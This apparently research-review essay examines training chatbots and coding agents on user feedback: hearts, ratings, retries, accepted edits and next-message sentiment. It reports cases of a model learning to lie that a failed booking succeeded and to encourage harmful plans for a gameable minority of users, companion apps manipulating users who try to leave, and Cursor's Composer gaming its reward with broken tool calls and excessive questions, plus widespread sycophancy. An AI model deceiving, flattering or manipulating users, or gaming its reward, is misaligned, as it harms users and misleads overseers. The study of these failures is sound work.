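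At a baseline of one heart per thousand replies, a 28% gain adds 280 hearts per million replies. Many people who never react may also have been happier, but heart counts don't measure that. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts.

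The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, though responses stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Goodbyes are the clearest case of the reward model giving a reply credit for a happy conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to leave hearts when they have what they want and are about to leave. The goodbye usually followed the user's satisfaction rather than causing it, but training rewarded goodbyes anyway. The most heavily optimised model repeatedly said "bye" to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

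By contrast, OpenAI's testers complained that the April update did too much to keep conversations going. Optimising for approval reinforces whatever happened to accompany approval in the data, so it doesn't reliably increase or reduce use.

Before any of this, the reward model's average score had correlated at .95 with the rate of hearts from real users across ten earlier versions of the assistant. But Meta had not directly optimised any of those versions for hearts, and a score that predicts well for such models can become misleading once a model is trained to raise it. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only for replies that already score well on helpfulness, which should allow the assistant to say goodbye when appropriate, but they leave testing this to future work.

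### Simulated users who can be swayed

About six months before Meta's paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined a more serious danger. It used simulated users, partly because the experiment might have been unethical with real ones. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which also supplied their ratings. Training then made the best-rated behaviour more likely and the worst-rated less likely.

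Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In another setting, it tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could get good ratings from them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions of these users did not call them gullible.

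Ordinary checks can miss behaviour that targets a small group of users. A tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from a group that makes up 2% of users. On standard sycophancy benchmarks, the model trained with 2% gameable users looked no different from the original. OpenAI's later sycophancy tests, which use conversations that resemble real traffic, are more likely to catch such behaviour if those conversations include the people it targets.

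The fixes worked only partly. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up to 75% of the training data, though it improved benchmark scores. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

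The experiment shows that if a small group of users rewards harmful replies, and the conversation reveals who belongs to it, a model can learn to identify that group during training. It can't show how common such users are, because the researchers decided which replies the simulated users would reward. They also acknowledge that one of their settings, in which users have a good experience after taking harmful advice, is unrealistic. Ratings from paid annotators carry less of this risk, because the model generally knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply. When users do the rating, the model can draw on the current conversation and, if it has a memory feature, on their earlier ones.

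## Whether users' approval of a chatbot tracks their benefit

In Williams and colleagues' experiment, some simulated users rewarded harmful replies because the researchers had built them to do so. Experiments with real people show a milder version of this, in which people give better ratings to advice that takes their side, even when they are in the wrong. It is less clear whether training on such ratings made today's chatbots agreeable.

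### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

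In the imagined disputes, participants who got the endorsing replies felt 62% and 43% more in the right than those who got the critical ones, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the real conflicts, they felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got endorsing ones. Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6% to 9% more, and were about 13% more inclined to return with similar questions.

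In the real conflicts, flattered participants rated the quality of replies 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale than criticised participants did. Given the spread of ratings implied by the paper's confidence interval, a randomly chosen flattered participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen criticised one about 59% of the time. One rating is therefore weak evidence of whether a reply was flattering, but a reward model trained on many thousands of ratings could easily learn that flattering replies tend to be rated higher.

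How much harm the flattery did depends on who was at fault. For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict more or less settles that. In the real conflicts, the chatbot had only one side's account, and some participants who decided against apologising may have owed nobody an apology. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions right after the conversation, not what later happened to the relationships. Part of the harm from a missing apology falls on the other person, who doesn't rate the chatbot.

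The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild endorsement. The ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism as much as enjoyment of flattery. Either way, a developer who trains a chatbot on such ratings discourages candour.

Participants rated the same reply lower when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply changed their view of the dispute just as much. Replies of this kind are also common. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

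### Ratings of real conversations

Anthropic looked for a similar pattern among users of its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify conversations by their potential to "disempower" the user by distorting their beliefs about reality, making moral judgments for them, or taking over personal decisions and actions. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

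The researchers then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it isn't merely a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

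However, a conversation with the potential for harm may not harm the user. Someone who asks for help with a message to an estranged sister, and sends what Claude wrote, has handed over a personal action but may be right to be pleased with the result. Conversations with signs of actual harm are more informative. Some users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgments and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. Those conversations got far fewer thumbs-ups than average. But when users had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, the share of thumbs-ups was above average.

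Ratings can therefore register harms that users recognize, such as a message they regret, but not harms they don't recognize, such as a false belief they think is something they learned. Training on judgments made after the outcome is known would help with regretted messages but do little about false beliefs that users still hold.

The regretful ratings come from different conversations and are not second ratings of the same ones, so they don't show how many satisfied users later changed their minds. They also leave out users who regretted something but never returned to that chat to complain. No one showed the same users a more careful reply to see how they would have rated it. A person who believes that the neighbours are spying on them may give many thumbs-ups for reasons that have little to do with Claude's agreement. Cheng and colleagues' experiments varied the reply, so they don't have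 this weakness, and the two studies therefore support each other.

### Users who notice

One objection is that people often complain about flattery, as they did after the GPT-4o update. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit community about ChatGPT, collected using search terms related to sycophancy. Many users found the constant praise irritating. One user building a startup deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported every one. About 8% of the discussion was about instructions for making the model less agreeable, and some people had moved to other chatbots.

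But Noshin and colleagues estimate that positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour were about as common as negative ones, at 10% and 9.5% of the discussion. These estimates are rough because they come from counting words on emotion lists. The people who valued affirmation were often dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation, and some said it got them through a crisis. For them, approval may have tracked a real benefit, at least for a while.

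The complaints also come from people who could check the chatbot's answers. The startup founder knew the ideas were bad, and others compared ChatGPT's answers with another model's or asked the same question from the opposite point of view. Someone who wants to know whether they owe a friend an apology rarely has or seeks such a check. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

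Much of the irritation is about gushing language, which is not the harmful part. One of the experiments with imagined disputes varied the tone of the replies as well as their content, making some warm and others machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Removing phrases like "What a beautiful question!" would satisfy many of the people on Reddit, but the chatbot would still give bad advice about quarrels.

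### Warmth and errors

A warm tone did no extra harm in that experiment, but training a model to sound warm can change the content of its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real chatbot conversations and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, and tested them on questions with verifiable answers.

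The warm models had higher error rates than the original models, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points, from 6.8 without any personal remark. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the gap was 11 points. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except for a drop in one small model's general knowledge score, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

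Training alone did not cause the rise in errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the change in errors ranged from 13 points fewer to 3 points more. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, with "can" in the title where the earlier version had "makes".

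Nobody rated the warm models, so this isn't direct evidence about approval. It is relevant because users seem to approve of warmth. Meta's assistant, for example, became more cheerful after training on hearts. The experiment also bears on where sycophancy comes from, because Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models only on examples to imitate, without ratings or comparisons, and the models still became more sycophantic.

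### Which stage of training makes a model agree

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, in which a model learns from judgments about which replies are better. If raters prefer agreement, the model should learn to agree. The best-known source for this explanation is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 study that Sharma also led. It found sycophancy in five commercial assistants, and found that both people and the preference models trained on their choices often favoured a well-written sycophantic reply.

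That argument is plausible, but testing it requires examining the model before preference training. Developers first *pretrain* a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it to imitate example replies, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. Preference training comes next, sometimes followed by a stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. Commercial developers rarely release the intermediate versions, but a few open projects do.

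In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three such projects on three sycophancy benchmarks. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues against it. The second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and the third measures how much it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. Scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

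| Benchmark | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
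| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On the self-image benchmark, which most resembles the quarrels in Cheng and colleagues' study, fine-tuning had already added 27 to 35 points. The largest late increase, nearly 12 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from the stage that rewards verifiable answers rather than anyone's approval.

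Yang and colleagues also tried to find the source in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and checked that pushing the model along this direction changed its behaviour. They also measured how strongly training examples activated the direction. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every project were also fine-tuning datasets.

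This comparison is weaker than the benchmark results. Preference training uses the difference between chosen and rejected replies, so the average agreeableness of the data matters less than which reply was chosen. Yang and colleagues report that chosen replies scored higher than rejected ones in all three projects, as the usual account predicts.

A bigger difficulty is that other companies' chatbots, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data. An open model that imitates them could pick up a habit that began with people's ratings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but can't rule it out because the companies don't publish their training methods.

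### Two kinds of giving way

Earlier studies disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic at all. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that they were measuring two different behaviours, and that counting changed answers confuses matters further. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions, and read off the probability that the model gave each option. A model's lead is

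$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer}),$$

and the *push* of a remark is the amount by which it reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and a wrong answer, B, 25%, so the right answer leads by about 0.7 in log probability. After further training, the probabilities are 95% and 2%, and the lead is about 3.9. If a user's remark, "I think the answer is B", reduces the lead by 1.5 in both models, only the base model switches to B, even though the remark influenced both equally. Further training did multiply leads by between 2 and 20, so trained models can look more independent than they are.

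By this measure, every base model deferred to a claim included with the question. A professor's opinion already carried more weight than that of a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". Later training often strengthened these effects but seldom reversed them. The released model ranked a pair of remarks in the same order as its base model in 196 of 200 comparisons.

When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers, abandoning no more than about a fifth of them at nearly every level of certainty. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they gave with low certainty, and between 6% and 52% of those they gave with the highest certainty. If the user named another option instead, trained models adopted it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same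 sentence came before the question. Several abandoned their most certain answers almost as readily as their least certain ones, which suggests that they were complying rather than weighing evidence.

Both studies find that models back down readily after fine-tuning, before any preference training. Both also find that the effect of preference training depends on the recipe, since it made Tülu 3 less likely to back down and the OLMo models more likely to. They differ over base models, which abandoned 59% to 78% of correct answers in Yang and colleagues' test but few in Yao and colleagues' test. This is probably because Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly elaborate rebuttals, with justifications and citations that a base model could treat as evidence, while Yao and colleagues used a bare objection.

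These models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Yao and colleagues' main results come from single-letter answers. Neither study shows what happens when a much larger model reasons at length before giving advice.

### What raters reward

If preference training adds little in these projects, perhaps raters like agreement less than is usually assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked three public datasets of human choices between replies. They graded how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since agreeing with a true claim, such as that Paris is the capital of France, isn't sycophancy. Each gap below is the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

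| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters prefer agreement only weakly overall, and often most strongly where it is deserved. But when users of Chatbot Arena made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, they strongly favoured the reply that went along with it. These raters, who judged answers to their own questions, are the most like a chatbot's ordinary users, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments covered the same subject. Annotators in the Community Alignment project slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the replies, so who the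 raters were may not explain the whole difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of the three datasets.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wrote 360 prompts that invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Choosing from more replies, which increases the preference model's influence, barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. The preference model was less favourable to such replies than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it did not discourage them either.

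The experiments on approval and the studies of open training pipelines can therefore both be right. Cheng et al. and Sharma et al. show what live users tend to reward. The pipeline studies show how much sycophancy particular preference-training stages added to particular open models. None of those stages used a reward from live users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings like the one OpenAI added to GPT-4o, so a small effect in Tülu 3 is not evidence that such a reward is safe. Users' preference for agreement also doesn't show that their ratings made any given chatbot sycophantic, since a model can become sycophantic by imitating agreeable examples. The order of the training stages matters too. SmolLM3 already sided with the user's opinion 92% of the time after fine-tuning, which left little for preference training to add.

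Training can also reward agreement without any human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade a small Llama model's replies during training, using instructions built around values such as supportiveness. Some of these instructions, written by another AI, rewarded replies that "validate their views". After 1,000 training steps, models graded for 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models graded for the opposite values. The researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to cause problems. Among 20 values chosen at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

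The same study found a larger effect without any training. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Agreement rose in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users and profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't measure how often this happens in practice, but a chatbot that remembers its users has this kind of information available when it answers.

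## Rewards read from behaviour in companion chatbots, coding assistants and agents

Only 1–3% of users press thumbs up or thumbs down on a chatbot's replies, according to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found in *Reading Between the Lines* that developers at Google rated 0.6% of turns. A company that wants more data can use implicit feedback. Han and colleagues used hearts, and they also list whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. Other behaviour is harder to interpret than a heart, which Han and colleagues chose partly because it is easy to read as approval.

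| Signal | When things go well | When things go badly |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversation | Absorbing work or good company | Repeated failure, or an argument |
| Return visit | Yesterday's help was worth having | The problem is still there, or the user can't break the habit |
| Many retries | The user enjoys seeing alternatives | The replies are poor |
| Accepted edit | The code works | Nobody checked it |
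| Undone edit | The user tried an idea and moved on | The code was wrong |
| Friendly next message | The user is satisfied | The user is being polite or sarcastic |

At Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. This may be partly because longer conversations have more chances to include a complaint. Even so, rewarding a coding assistant for long conversations would have counted many failures as successes.

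### Companion chatbots

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on users' behaviour. The chatbot, small by today's standards, wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted reward.

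The simplest version counted a reply as engaging if the user sent another message. Suppose a user tells the chatbot nine times that it has their name wrong, and leaves when the tenth reply gets it right. The nine wrong replies count as successes and the right one as a failure.

Another version used the app's retry button, which asks for a different reply. A reply counted as good unless the user pressed the button, so this label had a direction. The company tested both labels, and a combination of the two, on new users for thirty days. These are the changes relative to having no reward model:

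| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retry label hardly lengthened conversations but brought twice the gain in retention, so conversation length was a poor guide even to the company's commercial goal. Retention, however, still measures use rather than benefit.

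The continuation label also penalises any goodbye that the user accepts. Meta's hearts did the opposite and rewarded goodbyes even when nobody was leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o chatted with each app and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. Some made the user feel they were leaving too soon, some implied that the chatbot would suffer, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

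This audit doesn't show where the behaviour came from. A company might have asked for it in the chatbot's instructions, training on engagement might have reinforced it, or the model might have been imitating clingy characters in fiction. Chai, which in 2023 had trained its chatbot to prolong conversations, had the lowest rate of the five at 13.5%, while PolyBuzz had the highest at 59%.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. When Jessie replied with an ordinary farewell, they sent another 0.23 messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When Jessie replied, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Four other manipulative replies kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

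Participants also rated how much anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment they had felt. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped explain the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which suggests short bursts of protest. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. Participants gave these ratings after the chats ended, so they are weak evidence of what caused what. A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it directly compared randomly assigned groups. Among people who had chatted for 15 minutes, curiosity averaged 68 out of 100 after the "one more thing" reply and 52 after an ordinary farewell. Enjoyment was nearly the same in both groups, at 57 and 58 respectively.

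The researchers also read 250 of the chats that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving, and 43% of people replied politely. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough". A system that counts messages would record all these replies as engagement, and one that measures sentiment might record the polite ones as satisfaction.

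Manipulation could still drive users away, which would give a company a reason to stop. In a final experiment, people read a single exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, 70 after it begged them to stay, and only 43 after it said "one more thing". A company that tracked only cancellations might therefore remove the begging but keep "one more thing", the most effective tactic. However, real users might tire of that tactic if they heard it every evening for a month.

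### A reward that charges for interruptions

Code completion has a clearer signal. As a programmer types in the code editor Cursor, a model called Tab suggests the next change, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

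$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model should therefore show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an expected reward of +0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15.

More generally, if acceptance earns $a$ and rejection costs $c$, a suggestion is worth showing when

$$p > \frac{c}{a+c}.$$

If there is no penalty for a rejection, the threshold is zero and the model should always show a suggestion. If the penalty for a rejection is as large as the reward for an acceptance, the threshold is 50%. The designer's choice of $c$ sets how much an unwanted interruption matters. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

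The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often. A count of accepted suggestions alone would have shown almost no improvement.

Acceptance is still a weak measure of how useful a suggestion was. GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025) explains that this can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company also began to track how many accepted characters stayed in the code. When it then used reinforcement learning, an early version favoured longer completions and padded them with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

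### An agent trained on live use

Cursor's Composer is an agent that carries out requests by reading files, editing code and running commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains it on its users' behaviour. Cursor deploys a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and deploys it again, all in about five hours. When Cursor compared a new version with the old one on live users, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the improvement, since speed alone can change how people behave. Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of delay shortened Chai's conversations by 3%.

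Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, for instance with a malformed command. For example, if an edit scores 1 when the user keeps it and −1 when the user undoes it, a real attempt with a 30% chance of success averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a broken tool call has no penalty because the example is discarded. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor counted those calls as failures.

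Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised the agent for code it hadn't written, so it could ask too many questions without penalty. The share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Both problems involve how to score doing nothing. Tab can safely get zero for showing nothing because the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion and can keep typing. Someone who gives Composer a task has asked for something, so the reward has to penalize failing to attempt it.

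Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for an agent to get away with cheating in live use than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will object. That is plausible for broken tool calls, but users can't object to faults they overlook. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer finally saved to the project, 65.0% of what it had produced survived, compared with 55.9% when people and agents shared the writing. Yet the code written almost entirely by agents introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line.

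Rewarding code for surviving would therefore favour the sessions that produced less secure code. The two kinds of session may also differ in other ways, such as the projects involved. Baumann and colleagues note that a higher survival rate could mean either better code or less scrutiny, and the vulnerability figures are a reason to take the possibility of less scrutiny seriously.

### Satisfaction in the next message

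A complaint is more informative than a deleted edit because the user often says what went wrong. Several recent systems are designed to learn from such messages. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains personal agents during use on users' corrections and repeated requests, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements from training on feedback given in ordinary conversation. Both approaches depend on correctly identifying which messages express dissatisfaction.

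*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses the simplest method, which turns keywords in the user's next message into a reward between −1 and 1. Nam and colleagues instead used a language model to rate each follow-up message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Developers often paste in error messages, which the model tended to misclassify as anger, so the researchers used a second prompt to separate out the developer's own words and had the model score only those.

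This method found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, over 13 times as many as had ratings. Its labels matched human readers' 75% of the time overall and 85% of the time for negative messages. But readers agreed with only 75% of its neutral labels, which covered three-quarters of all turns. If readers saw sentiment in the remaining quarter of those neutral turns, the method missed it in about 19% of all turns, more than twice as many as it found.

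Human readers may also be wrong about what the user felt. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports that a model's satisfaction scores matched manual review in over 87% of cases, but the reviewers relied on cues, such as thanks and complaints, that are also available to a model. Results look much worse when users label their own reactions. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. Each method had to identify the messages that followed those replies. On a measure of how reliably a method ranks such messages above others, the best methods scored about 33% and GPT-5.1 about 26%, compared with 17.8% for random guessing.

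The mistakes show that a user's next message can be a poor guide to whether they were satisfied. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got them, and then asked for "5 more". The second request looks like it came from a satisfied user, but the person had marked the ten as dissatisfying. Another user's change of subject looked like a sign of dissatisfaction, but the user had simply moved on. A Japanese user told ChatGPT that it had the wrong television programme but did not mark the reply as dissatisfying.

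Knowing a user's past preferences makes it somewhat easier to predict whether a reply will satisfy them. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to predict users' ratings from the conversation up to and including the chatbot's reply, without the user's next message. The 90 Chinese users in their data rated each reply, and the same kind of reply could please one person and disappoint another. General-purpose model judges scored between 0.17 and 0.30 at finding dissatisfying replies, on a scale where 1 means catching them all with no false alarms. A judge that also had a summary of the user's past likes and dislikes scored 0.37.

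Politeness hides dissatisfaction, as it did when people reassured Jessie on their way out. Sarcasm can make dissatisfaction look like praise. A keyword method could give an agent credit for "Great, now nothing compiles", although a language model with the failed test results in its context is more likely to classify the message correctly. Users can also contradict an earlier request without saying so, and *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) found that language models often classed such messages as normal conversation.

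Silence is even harder to interpret because it leaves nothing to classify. About a third of the conversations at Google had only one message from the developer. A developer who got the right answer at once could leave the same record as one who gave up in disgust. Sessions can also go unrecorded. In a study by Baumann and colleagues, a language model rated the success of recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. They calculated that if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned without a record and deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6.

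Praise can be a bad reward even when a classifier reads it correctly. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined two large collections of public chatbot conversations and found that people often praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Rewarding that praise would teach a model to comply with such requests more often.

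Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints and used what users said was wrong to generate better replies for training. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Their classifier also missed most feedback. In conversations where they had labelled every message, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback. The more encouraging results in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* came from a method that also used each user's longer history, which may have made individual messages easier to interpret.

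### Rewards for surprise

A reward can be unrelated to value even when no user is involved. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes encourage an agent to explore by rewarding it for surprise. The agent predicts what it will see next, and its reward is the size of its prediction error, whether or not the surprise is useful. Suppose a pixel on a television showing static is 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25, however long the agent watches. The error for a blank wall soon falls to zero, so the television remains more rewarding to watch.

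*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this "noisy TV" problem by putting a television in a simulated maze and letting the agent change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions, since an agent can't get better at predicting static. Improvement is hard to measure, because random variation can look like progress. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent rewarded for the drop in error after each update ended with worse predictions on average than one that moved at random.

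## Asking users what they want: surveys and stated preferences

Early recommender systems relied on users' ratings, such as the stars that Netflix viewers gave to films. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that few people would rate everything they watched or read, so designers turned to clicks, purchases and other behaviour. Several platforms have since started asking users again, by surveying a small sample and training a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

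### From a few answers to everyone's feed

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this on a feed of recommended videos in 18 countries. Meta first showed people a one-question survey right after a video, asking how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like that one. The five answers ranged from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The survey appeared at random, whether or not the person had watched the video, so it could also reach people who had scrolled past in disgust.

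Meta collected nearly 64,000 answers. People who answer surveys differ from people who don't, so the researchers gave more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond. Suppose light users are half of all viewers but give only a fifth of the answers. Suppose also that 40% of light users like a kind of video, compared with 80% of heavy users. The raw average is 72%. Counting each light user's answer 2.5 times and each heavy user's 0.625 times gives the true figure, 60%.

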